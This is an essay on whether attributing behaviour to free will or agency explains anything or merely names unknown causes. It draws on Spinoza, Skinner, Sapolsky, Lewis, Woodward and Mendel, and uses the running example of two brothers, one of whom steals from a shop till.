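# Does "free will" explain behaviour or only name what is unexplained? The god-of-the-gaps objection to appeals to agency

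## What do "agency", "free will" and "god of the gaps" mean here?

Free will is the control over one's choices that philosophers usually think a person needs in order to deserve praise or blame. In everyday talk, people also use the idea to explain behaviour, as when they say that someone did something because he chose to. Critics compare this to the "god of the gaps", the theological mistake of crediting God with whatever science could not yet explain. On this view, "he chose to" only labels the part of human behaviour whose causes nobody has found, which shrinks as knowledge grows. The psychologist B. F. Skinner and the neurobiologist Robert Sapolsky have both argued along these lines. Their opponents reply that explaining an action and holding someone responsible for it are separate tasks, and that neither agency nor responsibility requires any cause to be missing.

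Suppose two brothers grow up in the same house with the same parents and go to the same school. At nineteen, one takes £200 from the till of the shop where he works. The other worked there a year earlier, for the same trusting owner, and took nothing. The family asks why, and an uncle says, "He chose to."

That remark could answer any of three questions. The first is what caused the difference between the brothers. The second, which concerns only the thief, is whether he took the money on purpose and for reasons or swept the notes into his bag by mistake. The third is the moral question of whether he deserves blame.

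Answering one of these questions may leave the others open. Suppose he took the money to pay off a debt. That gives his reason, but it doesn't explain why his brother, who may have had debts too, didn't do the same. Suppose instead that a doctor could trace the whole difference between them to a head injury at the age of six. The thief might still have wanted the money and planned the theft, and people would still argue about blame. If a man with a knife had been standing behind him, he would have had an excellent reason to empty the till but would deserve little or no blame. The uncle's remark is a decent answer to the question about purpose, since it rules out an accident. It seems a much weaker answer to the question about causes, because the honest brother chose too.

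### Agency

Agency is the capacity to act on purpose and for reasons. In the broadest sense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, it exists wherever one thing brings about a change in another. The narrower sense owes most to the philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who took intentional action as basic and tied it closely to acting for a reason. On their account, one event can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. For example, a thief might take money on purpose and thereby get a colleague sacked, which he neither wanted nor foresaw. Getting her sacked is still something he did, though not intentionally.

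What philosophers now call the standard theory of action also builds on Davidson's work. It holds that a movement is an intentional action when the agent's own desires, beliefs and intentions cause it in the right way. The phrase "in the right way" matters because the thief could mean to take the money and become so nervous at the thought that his hand jerks and knocks the notes into his open bag. His intention would then have caused the movement, but he would not have taken the money intentionally.

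On this theory agency is a kind of causation. Saying that the thief exercised agency means that his wish for cash and his belief that nobody was watching the till caused him to act. Some philosophers think this leaves the agent out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Carl Ginet, Timothy O'Connor and E. J. Lowe among these dissenters, who hold that a person can start an action spontaneously, for no reason and without prior intent, and that this power does not reduce to causation by mental states. The god-of-the-gaps objection is easier to make against such a power than against Davidson's beliefs and desires.

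### Free will and determinism

A person can have agency without having free will. A seven-year-old who steals sweets acts for a reason, and so, arguably, does a severe kleptomaniac, but many people hesitate to blame either as they would an ordinary adult. Free will also requires the right kind of control. In *Free Will*, a review of recent research, Waller (2019) distinguishes several things a person might need to control: the action itself, the decision behind it, and the traits and motives that shape the decision. A thief plainly controls his hand, but hardly anyone would say he controlled how his temperament was formed. Much of the dispute about free will is about which of these things a person must control.

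People sometimes blame others to change their future behaviour, as when a parent scolds a child so that she won't misbehave again. This can be useful whether or not the child deserves the scolding. The dispute over free will is mainly about desert, the idea that blame fits what a person did and their state of mind when they did it.

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Waller explains it with a thought experiment by Eddy Nahmias and colleagues, who imagine a universe that is replayed repeatedly from the same conditions under the same laws. On every replay, a woman named Jill decides at the same moment to steal a necklace, and steals it. If the actual world is like that, the thief also empties the till on every replay. He might still have left the money alone if the owner had put up a camera or his brother had rung him that morning.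 Determinism means only that the theft follows when everything earlier is exactly as it was.

The main positions on free will are easiest to see as ways out of an inconsistency. Each of these claims has some appeal:

- People are responsible for some of what they do, in the sense that they deserve praise or blame for it.
- Nobody is responsible in that sense for behaviour that prior causes fully determine.
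- Prior causes fully determine all human behaviour.

They cannot all be true, since any two of them rule out the one left over.

Compatibilists think people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions are fully caused. They point out that in a wholly deterministic world, a man forced at knifepoint to rob a till would still differ from a man who robs it because he wants the money, and they think this difference is the one that matters for blame. Compatibilists need not believe that determinism is true.

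Incompatibilists think determinism would rule out free will. Peter van Inwagen gave their best-known argument in 1983, and Waller quotes an informal version. If determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and events in the remote past. We have no say over what happened before we were born or over what the laws are, so we have no say over what follows from them, including our own acts. Some who accept this argument, called libertarians (the name has nothing to do with the political doctrine), still believe in responsibility and conclude that prior causes do not determine every choice. Others, called free will sceptics, give up responsibility, at least the kind that involves deserving praise or blame.

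The triad simplifies both camps a little. Many libertarians accept that beliefs and desires cause free choices, provided that they do not determine them. These libertarians need free choices to be undetermined, but not uncaused. And some sceptics do not disagree with physicists who think that the world contains real chance, but they doubt that chance would give anyone more control than determinism does.

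*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports an autumn 2020 survey of professional philosophers, which 1,785 of the 7,685 invited (23%) completed. On free will, 59.2% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 18.8% towards libertarianism and 11.2% towards the view that there is no free will. Most of the rest were undecided, combined several views or objected to the question. The survey's results page, PhilPeople's *Free will*, also compares responses from similar groups of departments, most of them leading ones, in 2009 and 2020. In these groups, compatibilism rose from 59.1% to 62.8%, while libertarianism fell from 13.8% to 12.8% and the denial of free will from 12.2% to 10.0%.

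So a minority of philosophers believe that free will exists and requires a break in the chain of determining causes, though the view is far from fringe. These figures call for some caution because more than three quarters of those invited did not finish the survey, and outside a few English-speaking countries the invitations went only to philosophers who publish in English. Bourget and Chalmers do not treat the majority view as a guide to the truth, because they think it unclear whether philosophy converges on the truth.

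### Explained and unexplained variance

Much of the evidence about the causes of behaviour is statistics on groups, where "explained" has a technical meaning that is easy to misread. The example can be extended to four teenagers: the two brothers, now with a poor home and a longer record, and another pair of brothers from a rich home. In one year the thief steals eight times and the other three boys never steal, so the average is two thefts. Variance measures how widely people spread around the average, and it equals the average of their squared distances from it. The distances here are 6, −2, −2 and −2. Their squares are 36, 4, 4 and 4, which add up to 48, so the variance is 48/4 = 12.

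A researcher tries to guess each boy's total from family income alone. Her best guess is the average for his home, which is four for the poor home and zero for the rich one. She is wrong by four thefts for each of the poor brothers and exactly right about the other two. Her squared errors are 16, 16, 0 and 0, and their average is 8. Using income has reduced the variance from 12 to 8, so a statistician would say that income explains a third of it. The other two thirds are the residual, or unexplained variance. All of the residual here comes from the difference between the thief and his honest brother, which income cannot explain because both have the same family income.

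Suppose she then asks about friends and learns that only the thief, of the four, has friends who steal. With that fact added, her guesses fit perfectly and the residual drops to zero. Her information has changed, but his thefts and motives are the same. Anyone who had called the residual "his free choice" would now have to say that he never made one. Twin studies raise the same problem on a much larger scale, since identical twins who grow up together still turn out differently.

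"Explained" here means "predicted", and a good predictor need not be a cause. Perhaps the boy began stealing and then found friends who did the same. With only four cases, almost any trait unique to the thief, such as left-handedness, would predict the thefts as well as his friends do. A residual can also include errors in the data, such as thefts that a boy forgot or hid. Variance measures only differences between people. If all four boys had stolen eight times each, the variance would be zero, but the thirty-two thefts would still need explaining.

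### Where the phrase "god of the gaps" comes from

A god-of-the-gaps argument moves from "this has no known cause" to "this is the work of God", or of whatever else the speaker puts in God's place. Atheists now use the phrase freely, but Christians made the objection famous.

Henry Drummond, an evangelist and naturalist, set out to reconcile Darwin with the Bible in his *Lowell Lectures on the Ascent of Man* of 1893. In the chapter *Involution*, printed in 1894, he criticised "reverent minds" who search nature for gaps, "gaps which they will fill up with God". He objected that they treat ignorance as evidence, "as if our ignorance of a thing were the stamp of its divinity", and that they stake their faith on science failing and have no answer ready for when it succeeds. His most interesting objection is that reserving a few special events for God excludes him from all the others: "If God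 appears periodically, He disappears periodically." Drummond preferred a God at work throughout nature, in the growth of a flower as much as in the first creation of atoms.

The German theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer came to a similar view in a Nazi prison, where he was reading a book on physics by Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. *Science and Religion in the Theology of Dietrich Bonhoeffer* (Holder, 2009) quotes his letter of 29 May 1944, which rejects God as a stop-gap. Bonhoeffer wrote that the frontier of knowledge is bound to move outwards, so a God who lives beyond it must keep retreating. He said believers should look for God "in what we know, not in what we don't know", and he extended the point from science to death, suffering and guilt. In another passage from the prison letters, quoted in *Dietrich Bonhoeffer and Religionless Christianity*, he complains that religious people bring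 God on like a stage device whenever knowledge or strength runs out, and says he would rather speak of God "not on the boundaries but at the centre".

Holder retells a historical example from Weizsäcker's book. Johannes Kepler saw God's hand in the simple mathematical laws he found in the planets' motions. Isaac Newton derived those laws from deeper ones but could not explain why the solar system was stable, and thought God must be at work there. Pierre-Simon Laplace later offered a natural explanation, so God was no longer needed to keep the system stable. This did not undermine Kepler's view of God, which rested on what astronomers did understand.

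Charles Coulson, a mathematician and well-known Methodist lay preacher, brought the phrase into general use with his book *Science and Christian Belief* (1955), where he noted that such gaps tend to shrink. Ernest Barnes, the Bishop of Birmingham, had used the same words in 1933, although Counterbalance's *God of the Gaps* credits Coulson with coining them. Holder quotes a 1958 lecture in which Coulson advised those facing the scientifically unknown "to become better scientists" and keep working until the unknown thing fits with the rest.

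Drummond's theological point applies to human choice with little change. If the thief's choice explains only what his home and friends do not, then he played no part in the rest of his conduct. But Drummond, Bonhoeffer and Coulson all continued to believe in God, and changed only where they looked for him. Anyone who uses their warning to show that agency does not exist also needs the premise that agency could exist only in the gaps.

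## Why would "he chose to" be no explanation at all?

People who call free will a god of the gaps usually have two arguments in mind and switch between them. The first is about what anyone learns now from "he chose to". The second is a prediction about what scientists will find later. Either could be wrong even if the other is right, so they are best stated separately.

The naming argument runs:

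1. A statement explains why someone did something only if it adds something to the fact that he did it.
2. "He did it of his own free will" adds only that the speaker knows of no cause.
3. So "he did it of his own free will" does not explain why he did it.

The shrinking argument runs:

1. People once put certain behaviour down to free will because they did not know what caused it.
2. When researchers found the causes, people stopped putting that behaviour down to free will.
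3. The behaviour that people put down to free will today differs only in that nobody has found its causes yet.
4. So people will have to give up free will as an explanation of the rest as well.

The naming argument does not depend on past or future scientific discoveries. Its conclusion is modest, since a poor explanation can still mention something real. A coroner who writes that a man died because he was mortal has not explained the death, but the man was certainly mortal. The shrinking argument has a bolder conclusion, but it works only if "free will" means something definite, because no discovery could count against a phrase with no content. Anyone who uses both arguments must therefore hold that "free will" implies that no earlier cause settled what the person would do, but does not explain how the person settled it.

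### Spinoza's two stones

The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza used the naming argument against both the will of God and the human will in his *Ethics* (1677). In the appendix to Part I, he imagines that a stone falls from a roof and kills a man. Someone explains that the wind was blowing and the man was walking past. When asked why the wind was blowing just then, they answer that the sea had been rough the day before. When asked why the man was there, they answer that a friend had invited him. The questions continue until they run out of causes and take refuge in the will of God, which Spinoza calls "the sanctuary of ignorance".

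He thought people did the same with their own will. They believe they are free because they are conscious of what they want but not of what made them want it. When they say that human actions depend on the will, he writes in Part II, this is "a mere phrase without any idea to correspond thereto", because none of them knows what the will is or how it moves the body. In Part III he says that people who attribute an action to the mind are either using words without meaning or admitting, in impressive language, that they don't know its cause.

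Spinoza's other stone appears in a letter to his friend Schuller. It is set moving and becomes conscious in mid-flight. It notices its effort to keep going but knows nothing of the push that started it, so it concludes that it is flying because it wants to. He thought that a baby who wants milk and a drunk who says things he will regret make the same mistake.

Spinoza's stone is a good picture of how someone could feel free and be wrong, but it is weaker as an argument that people actually are wrong. Most readers will picture a stone that would land in the same place whatever it wanted, whereas the thief in the shop would have left the till alone if he had not wanted money. Spinoza held that a decision and the matching state of the body are one thing described in two ways, so he needed to deny only that decisions lack causes, not that they are real. In the same letter, he granted that a person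 whom nobody forces to act against his will has free will in that respect.

The drunk is a more awkward case for anyone who relies on the feeling of freedom, because he feels as free as a sober man does. The feeling therefore cannot be what separates things said freely from things that are not. Spinoza adds that people seem to make decisions in their dreams, and asks whether the mind has two sorts of decision, one illusory and one free. He does not expect the feeling to disappear once people learn better, pointing out that someone who knows the sun's true distance still sees it as near.

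### Skinner's inner man

B. F. Skinner, the American psychologist who wanted to explain behaviour from outward circumstances and past experience, developed the naming argument in much more detail. *Science and Human Behavior* (1953) gives the example of a professor. If he turns up in the wrong classroom, people say that his mind is absent. If he forgets to set the reading, they say it has slipped his mind, and if he repeats what others have said, they say he borrows his ideas. People always credit the mind with exactly the properties that would account for what he did, and Skinner concludes that they invent it on the spot.

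Skinner's main example is a man who goes without water, becomes thirsty and then drinks a glass of water. If an observer infers the thirst from the drinking, then "he drank because he was thirsty" is circular. If the observer infers it from the hours without water, those hours alone would have predicted the drinking. Skinner makes a similar complaint about saying that a man stole a loaf "because he was hungry". One still has to learn what made him hungry, and Skinner says that would have been enough to explain the theft. He did not deny that hunger and thirst exist, but he thought a science of behaviour could do without them.

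The first part of this is right. Nobody should explain a man's drinking by his thirst when the drinking is the only evidence of the thirst. But there can be other evidence, such as the concentration of salt in his blood, and Skinner concedes that independent information about the inner state would let a psychologist predict the drinking without knowing the man's history. The second part goes too far. If a power cut lets a freezer warm up and the meat spoils, one can predict the spoiled meat from the power cut alone, but the warmth still explains why it spoiled.

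The linguist Noam Chomsky attacked this part of Skinner's programme in *The Case Against B.F. Skinner* (1971). He argued that an engineer who did not understand a device would study its inputs and outputs, then form and test a theory of its internal states, and he saw no reason to forbid psychologists from doing the same. Skinner often pointed out that physics advanced when physicists stopped attributing wishes to falling bodies. Chomsky replied that rocks have no wishes, and that Skinner would have to show that people have none either.

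Chomsky also criticised Skinner's view that we persuade people by pointing to things they associate with good consequences. If persuasion were only that, Chomsky argued, a persuasive argument would work just as well with its steps shuffled. When a smoker quits because a doctor has convinced her that she will otherwise die of lung cancer, she has followed an argument, and whether it moves her depends on its content.

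The naming argument does not rule out explanations that cite reasons. "He took the £200 to pay off a debt" leads one to expect that he paid the debt, and that he would have left the till alone if a friend had lent him the money. Neither follows from the mere fact that he took it. "He took it of his own free will" gives the family much less information. It does rule out his being forced at knifepoint, so the premise that the phrase adds only ignorance is slightly too strong. But it does not explain the difference between the brothers, and the naming argument succeeds on that point.

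By the time of *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), Skinner was calling his target "autonomous man", an inner person who initiates behaviour without being caused to. Skinner says we appeal to this inner person when we cannot understand why someone behaves as they do, and that his function is to supply "an explanation which will not be explained in turn". Skinner adds that, for a science of behaviour, "autonomous" means miraculous.

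Every explanation has to stop somewhere, so stopping at autonomous man is not a fault in itself. Physicists stop at laws that they cannot derive from anything deeper, but they can use those laws to predict a great deal. Appealing to autonomous man doesn't help a psychologist predict which brother will steal.

### From some behaviour to all of it

In the same passage, Skinner argues that autonomous man explains only what we cannot yet explain in other ways, and so "he naturally loses status as we come to know more about behavior". Bonhoeffer had written of God in much the same terms, describing him as constantly retreating as knowledge advances.

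Spinoza had already made a more careful argument of this type. His opponents thought that a body could never build a temple or paint a picture unless a mind directed it. He replied that nobody had yet found the limits of what a body can do by the laws of nature alone, and that sleepwalkers do things that amaze them when they wake. He used these surprises to show that his opponents could not rule out a purely physical explanation, which takes a good deal less evidence than predicting how the whole inquiry would end, as Skinner did from past surprises.

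Chomsky accused Skinner of presenting a promise as if it were a result. He divided Skinner's claims into those about what psychologists had discovered and those about what science was bound to discover. He found no evidence in the book for the discoveries, and he thought the predictions were either dogmatic or uninteresting. If Skinner meant that science must one day show that the environment completely determines behaviour, he was announcing the result of an inquiry before anyone had carried it out. If he meant that only prediction from the environment counts as scientific understanding, then such understanding might turn out to have limits. Chomsky thought it conceivable that someone who knew everything about a person's genes and history could still predict very little, or even that the brain works by unknown physical principles that provide for free choice.

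Those unknown principles are a promise too, but Chomsky needed only the possibility that they exist, because Skinner had said what science was bound to find. Chomsky also wrote that there was virtually no scientific evidence about how human behaviour is determined. Geneticists and neuroscientists have since collected a great deal of evidence about its causes, which makes a forecast like Skinner's more reasonable than it was in 1971, though it is still a forecast. Where Skinner's own theory failed to explain how people produce sentences they have never heard, Chomsky appealed to an internal grammar. That is a theory about what goes on inside a speaker, and it does not support the idea of an uncaused chooser.

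Sapolsky, the Stanford neurobiologist, has far more biology to draw on and looks inside the body as well as outside it. *Behave* (2017) begins with a single act and works backwards through the second before it, the preceding hours and days, adolescence, the womb and the evolution of the species. In *It's Complicated*, his review of the book for The American Scholar, Michael Shermer reports that Sapolsky quotes the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who described free will as "internal forces I do not understand" and so treated the term as a name for what is unexplained.

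In *Behave*, Sapolsky mainly argues against what he calls "mitigated free will", the view that a brain injury or an addiction may excuse some acts, but that a little person inside the head is in charge the rest of the time. He objects that the boundary between the two is arbitrary. As Shermer recounts, Sapolsky notes that magnetic pulses to the cortex can temporarily change people's moral decisions and their generosity. He also thinks that a child's hard work is as much a product of biology as her cleverness, although adults like to give her personal credit only for the hard work.

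This is a sound objection to anyone who explains the talent by biology but treats the effort as if it had no cause. It leaves open whether effort deserves credit for some other reason.

In a passage quoted by Quillette (2017), Sapolsky imagines that people in the future will look back at us as we look back at bloodletting and at the fifteenth-century experts who condemned witches, and will think, "My God, the things they didn't know then."

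### Epilepsy and schizophrenia

Sapolsky discusses witches in *Behave* because courts burned women as witches for having epileptic fits, which seems barbaric now that doctors understand the disease. This account comes from a 2017 post on Why Evolution Is True, the blog of the biologist Jerry Coyne, who agrees with Sapolsky about free will. In *Determined* (2023), as *A Critical Review of Determined* retells it, Sapolsky adds that people held those with epilepsy, and later their parents, morally to blame for the seizures. Hardly anyone in a modern hospital would do so. The law may stop a person with seizures from driving, but people don't treat the ban as a punishment, and Sapolsky thinks we could learn to treat every dangerous person the same way.

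Sapolsky's more recent example is schizophrenia, which psychoanalysts once attributed to bad parenting. They had a sneering name for mothers who believed it was a brain disease. The families were furious and campaigned against the psychoanalysts, whom Sapolsky angrily calls "scumbags". *A Critical Review of Determined* points out that this is an odd insult in a book that rejects blame. The outburst doesn't refute him, since he admits he hasn't managed to live by his own view. At the end of the chapter Coyne discusses, Sapolsky says he can't really imagine how to live as if there were no free will, and suggests saving the effort for when we judge others harshly.

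Both histories are good reasons for compassion, but they fit the shrinking argument less well than they seem to. The psychoanalysts blamed schizophrenia on the mother, which was a wrong explanation rather than a missing one. Better research cleared the mothers by showing that they had not made their children ill, without anyone finding out what had caused the mothers' own behaviour. The witch trials are similar, since witchcraft was itself a theory of why a woman had fits.

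It is harder to say why a diagnosis of epilepsy excuses someone. Suppose a man's arm strikes a stranger during a seizure. We might excuse him because the blow had a cause, or because the cause bypassed his reasons. He had no aim in striking, and no threat or plea could have stopped him. Both descriptions are true of the seizure, so we can't tell from the history of epilepsy which one is the reason for excusing him.

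Other cases can separate having a cause in the brain from bypassing a person's reasons. Suppose a woman with epilepsy plans a fraud in the months between two seizures. Her planning has causes in her brain just as her seizures do, but her doctor would not offer the diagnosis as an excuse for the fraud. Or suppose a man who knows he has frequent seizures drives anyway, has one at the wheel and hits a cyclist. People would blame him for driving, not for the convulsion. In both cases, people excuse only what bypasses the person's reasons.

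In his review of *Determined*, the compatibilist philosopher John Martin Fischer argues that doctors have found certain kinds of cause that reduce or remove responsibility, and can say how those causes differ from ordinary practical reasoning. To conclude that any causal explanation would excuse in the same way is, he writes, "a hasty generalization of monumental proportions".

People do not always stop speaking of choice once they know the causes. In 1953 Skinner wrote that the bodily mechanism of thirst was not yet well understood. Physiologists have since worked out much of it, and people still say that they chose to have a glass of water. Sapolsky's examples, by contrast, come from illness, where the cause interferes with a person's control.

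Sapolsky can reply that people's present habits of blame could be wrong, as the witch-finders' habits were, so a description of those habits does not settle what anyone deserves. The line between illness and ordinary reasoning is also less clear than the seizure case suggests. A man with schizophrenia who attacks his neighbour because he believes the neighbour is poisoning him acts for a reason, but his illness caused the belief. Anyone who excuses him has to say how badly a disease must distort a person's reasoning to excuse an act, and the history suggests that people often draw that line too harshly. Fischer agrees that a person's background can reduce blame and that luck should make us humble about assigning it.

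### "No room" for free will

Sapolsky could insist that the seizure and the fraud are alike in the relevant respect, because earlier causes settled both. But this assumes that a decision settled by earlier causes cannot be free, which compatibilists deny. His reviewers complain that he never argues for this assumption. In *Determined* he concedes that no single scientific result disproves free will, but says that the results together leave "no room" for it. The Quillette review, *Robert Sapolsky is Wrong*, asks what sort of space free will was supposed to occupy, and finds an unstated premise that a determined event can't be free. The reviewer adds that if this premise were simply true, Sapolsky could have stated it in a sentence instead of writing a book.

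The premise also underlies Sapolsky's challenge to his opponents to show him a neuron, or a whole brain, that produced some behaviour independently of its biological past. Fischer replies that meeting the challenge would not establish free will, because a neuron that fired purely at random might meet it, and randomness gives nobody control over anything. Sapolsky accepts this about quantum randomness elsewhere in the book. The Quillette reviewer objects that people feel pain even though no single neuron does. This shows that a capacity may belong to a person without belonging to any one of her cells, but not that people have free will, and the reviewer distinguishes having a will from having a free one.

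Sapolsky describes a university graduation at which a man is emptying the bins behind the happy families. According to Sapolsky, if this man and a graduate had had each other's genes, prenatal environment and childhood, they would have changed places. Fischer doubts that anyone has shown this to be true. Even if it is, he says, the swap illustrates determinism without settling whether the graduate, with the past he actually had, acted freely when he sat down to study.

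Very few philosophers locate free will in what biology has yet to explain. Compatibilists, who are the majority, mostly locate it in abilities such as weighing reasons, which would still exist if biologists explained them completely. Libertarians do need choices that earlier events leave open, but whether such choices exist doesn't depend on how much anyone knows. If a complete biology included real chance in the right place, libertarians would still have the openness they need. The geneticist Kevin Mitchell, whom Fischer quotes against Sapolsky, calls free will "an evolved biological function".

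In fairness, Sapolsky is writing for the general public, and the uncle who said "he chose to" is not a philosopher. If judges and jurors think of free will as whatever biology has not explained, the shrinking argument is a good argument against their view, even if it does not apply to the views of most people who write about free will professionally.

Sapolsky also compares a dangerous person to a car with faulty brakes, which we should keep off the road but not hate. *A Critical Review of Determined* responds with the example of an office. The staff differ in their hormones, genes and childhoods, yet most arrive on time because they know their colleagues expect it. Expectations don't affect brakes, and any complete account of behaviour has to include this difference between people and cars. The difference shows that holding people to account can be useful, but not that they deserve it, and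 Sapolsky already accepts punishment that deters.

One could repair the shrinking argument by replacing the premise about undiscovered causes with determinism and incompatibilism. But those two imply the conclusion by themselves, so the witches and the mothers add nothing to the repaired argument.

The histories can support a smaller claim, which Sapolsky also makes. Fischer notes, with some puzzlement, that *Determined* sets out to show that there is no free will, "or at least that there is much less" than people generally assume. Courts and doctors have blamed many people for what an illness did, and there is little reason to think they have found every such case. That is decent evidence that there is much less free will than people assume. Concluding that there is none requires an argument that being caused is enough to make an action unfree, and more diagnoses cannot provide that argument.

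## When does naming an unknown cause explain something?

In Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), doctors examining a candidate for their profession ask him why opium makes people sleep. He replies that it has a "dormitive virtue", a power whose nature is to make the senses drowsy. They applaud and admit him. Philosophers have used the phrase ever since as the standard example of an explanation that explains nothing, and people who dismiss "he chose to" as an empty label make much the same objection. But scientists have often named a cause before they knew what it was, and some of those names turned out to be very useful.

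Taylor, in *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle*, describes two complaints about the candidate's answer, one for each way of reading it. If "opium has a dormitive virtue" just means that opium reliably puts people to sleep, the candidate has repeated the question. Joseph Glanvill, writing in the 1660s, called such an answer "an empty dry return to the Question". If the virtue is something further, hidden in the opium, nobody knows what it is, and more virtues are easy to invent. Nicolas Malebranche complained that philosophers gave fire a separate faculty for each thing it could do, such as drying, hardening and softening. Skinner made a similar complaint about the professor's mind, which gains a new property with every slip the professor makes.

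The philosopher David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation* (1986), is more sympathetic to the candidate. He holds that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history, which is all the events that led up to it. The information can be vague or even negative, as when someone says that a CIA man was present at a death by pure coincidence. Lewis tests whether the dormitive virtue carries any information by looking for a story that it rules out. Suppose that opium does nothing, and that the merchants who sell it as a sleeping drug follow their customers and secretly give them a real one. If the candidate is right, that story is false, because the cause is something in the opium itself.

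Nobody believes the story about the merchants, but similar explanations are more plausible. Patients might fall asleep because they expect to, or because they take their opium at bedtime. A doctor could check by giving half of them a dummy pill instead of opium. Someone who accepts the candidate's answer also has reason to look inside opium for a better one. The German pharmacist Friedrich Sertürner did so in the early nineteenth century and isolated morphine.

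Lewis does not think the answer is good. True information can be too weak, already known, or unrelated to what the listener wants to know. The examiners already assumed that opium was responsible and wanted to know how it worked. Taylor notes that philosophers object less when the phrase explains a particular case. If Laura falls asleep at lunch and her family fears that she is ill, it is news to them that she took opium, which has a dormitive virtue.

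How much a label explains therefore depends on the question. Lewis says he visited Melbourne rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends and plenty of trains was also a cause of the visit, but it would equally have been a cause of a visit to Oxford, so it does not explain why he went to one and not the other. Similarly, "he chose to" does not explain why one brother stole and the other did not, since the honest brother also made a choice.

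### Entelechies and magnets

In 1891 the German embryologist Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo and found that each could grow into a whole animal. He came to think that no mechanical process could explain this, and concluded that a nonmaterial agent, which he called an entelechy, directs the growth of living things. *Revisiting the Logical Empiricist Criticisms of Vitalism* (Chen, 2019) recounts the reply of the philosopher and physicist Philipp Frank. He agreed that biologists had no mechanical explanation of many such facts, but objected that Driesch had neither considered every possible explanation nor shown that biologists would never find one. Frank held that a gap in mechanical explanation could not justify an entelechy any more than it could justify a miracle. Driesch needed a rule, such as one for how much of an egg biologists could remove before it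 stopped growing into a whole animal.

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, made a similar demand of every explanation. They thought that a full explanation contains general laws and a description of the circumstances, and that the event follows logically from the two together. Anyone who had this information in advance could therefore have predicted the event. Entelechies fail this requirement because there are no such laws about them. Gravitational fields are as invisible as entelechies, but physicists have testable laws about how strong they are and how bodies move in them. Rudolf Carnap made the same point in a debate with Driesch, who had cited magnetism as a precedent. Physicists can predict that a magnetised needle, hung by its middle, will turn until one end points north, but Driesch could offer no such prediction about entelechies.

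Hempel and Oppenheim accepted motives as explanations of actions, since a person's desires and beliefs exist before the action and can be among its causes. They objected to motives that people make up afterwards and never test. In an example they borrowed from the sociologist Edgar Zilsel, a town endures long, heavy bombing. If morale collapses, we find that easy to understand, but we would find defiance just as easy to understand. An account that fits both outcomes equally well gives no reason to expect either, and "he chose to" fits every outcome except accidents and compulsion.

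But a strict demand for prediction would also rule out much that people rightly count as explanation. Hempel and Oppenheim mention a car that overturned because a tyre burst at high speed. Nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone, so they class this as an incomplete explanation. "He took the money to pay off a debt" is incomplete in the same way, because many people in debt never steal. Hempel and Oppenheim allow that an incomplete explanation can still point researchers in the right direction, but they give no easy way to distinguish an explanation like the burst tyre from an appeal to entelechy without first finding the laws.

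### What would have made a difference?

The philosopher James Woodward offered an account of causation in *Making Things Happen* (2003). He drew on an older idea, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) states as "If A had not occurred, C would not have occurred". Woodward's version concerns what would happen if someone intervened to change just one thing. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand will not make it rain.

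Put simply, X helps to explain Y if some intervention on X alone would change Y. In symbols, let Y(x) be the value that Y would have if someone set X to x. Then X helps to explain Y if there are two values, x₁ and x₂, for which

Y(x₁) ≠ Y(x₂).

If chance is involved, the intervention need only change the probability of Y. "Alone" means that the intervention affects Y only through X and does not coincide with another cause of Y. The test requires neither a strict law nor knowledge of how X works. The burst tyre passes the test because the car would have stayed upright if the tyre had held.

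Now let Y be 1 if the thief takes the money and 0 if he leaves it, and let X be whether he chose to take it. Lewis insists that a cause must be distinct from its effect, and the intervention test needs the same condition. If the uncle means by "he chose to" only that the thief took the money on purpose, X and Y are not distinct. It is still true that the thief would not have taken the money if he had not chosen to, but his choice does not explain the taking, just as having no wife does not explain why a man is a bachelor.

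The uncle might instead mean that the thief made up his mind on the bus that morning. That decision is a separate, earlier event, and it passes the test, because the theft would not have happened if a friend had rung and talked him out of it. So "he chose to" can give some causal information, but not much, since the family still doesn't know what the friend would have had to say to change his mind.

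Suppose the uncle had said, "He chose to, because he expected to get away with it." X is now the thief's estimate of the chance that the owner would catch him. Suppose also that he steals whenever his estimate is below 30%, and that on the day it was 5%. He would still have stolen at 10%, but not at 50%. Y(0.05) is 1 and Y(0.5) is 0, so his expectation helps explain the theft.

His expectation is distinct from the theft. He had it beforehand, and a friend could have asked him about it. The owner could also have changed it while changing little else, for instance by putting up a dummy camera, which would have raised the thief's estimate of his chance of being caught without raising the actual chance. If the owner had also accused him of dishonesty, and he had then taken nothing, that would be weaker evidence that his expectation made the difference, because he might have held back out of shame.

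The uncle could still be wrong. If the thief was desperate enough to steal in full view of a camera, then Y(x) is 1 for every x and his expectation explains nothing. But the family would know what sort of evidence to look for. They would also know to ask whether the honest brother had expected to get away with stealing, because if he had, something else must explain why only one of them stole.

Skinner would ask what made the thief so confident, but the philosopher Peter Lipton points out that an explanation need not itself be explained. Some philosophers would object to treating the thief's reasons as causes, but those who accept that they are causes can test them like any other causes.

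### Mendel's factors

Gregor Mendel published his experiments on peas in 1866, long before anyone knew that genes consist of DNA. In modern terms, his theory was that each plant has two factors for seed shape, one from each parent, and passes on one of them at random. A seed with at least one factor for roundness is round. When Mendel bred hybrids of round and wrinkled peas with themselves, he counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio very close to three to one.

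The theory also implies that a third of the round seeds have two factors for roundness and the rest have one of each kind, which nobody could see by looking at them. Mendel grew 565 plants from round seeds. If he was right, about 188 of them should have produced only round seeds and about 377 both sorts. The actual numbers were 193 and 372.

Unlike Driesch's entelechies, Mendel's factors came with a rule he could use to make predictions. In 1990 plant scientists found that wrinkled peas have an extra piece of DNA in the middle of a gene for an enzyme that helps to make starch. They had found out what one of Mendel's factors was, and nobody took this as a defeat for him or said that it left less room for his factors. If a placeholder stands for something real, its role does not have to shrink as knowledge grows.

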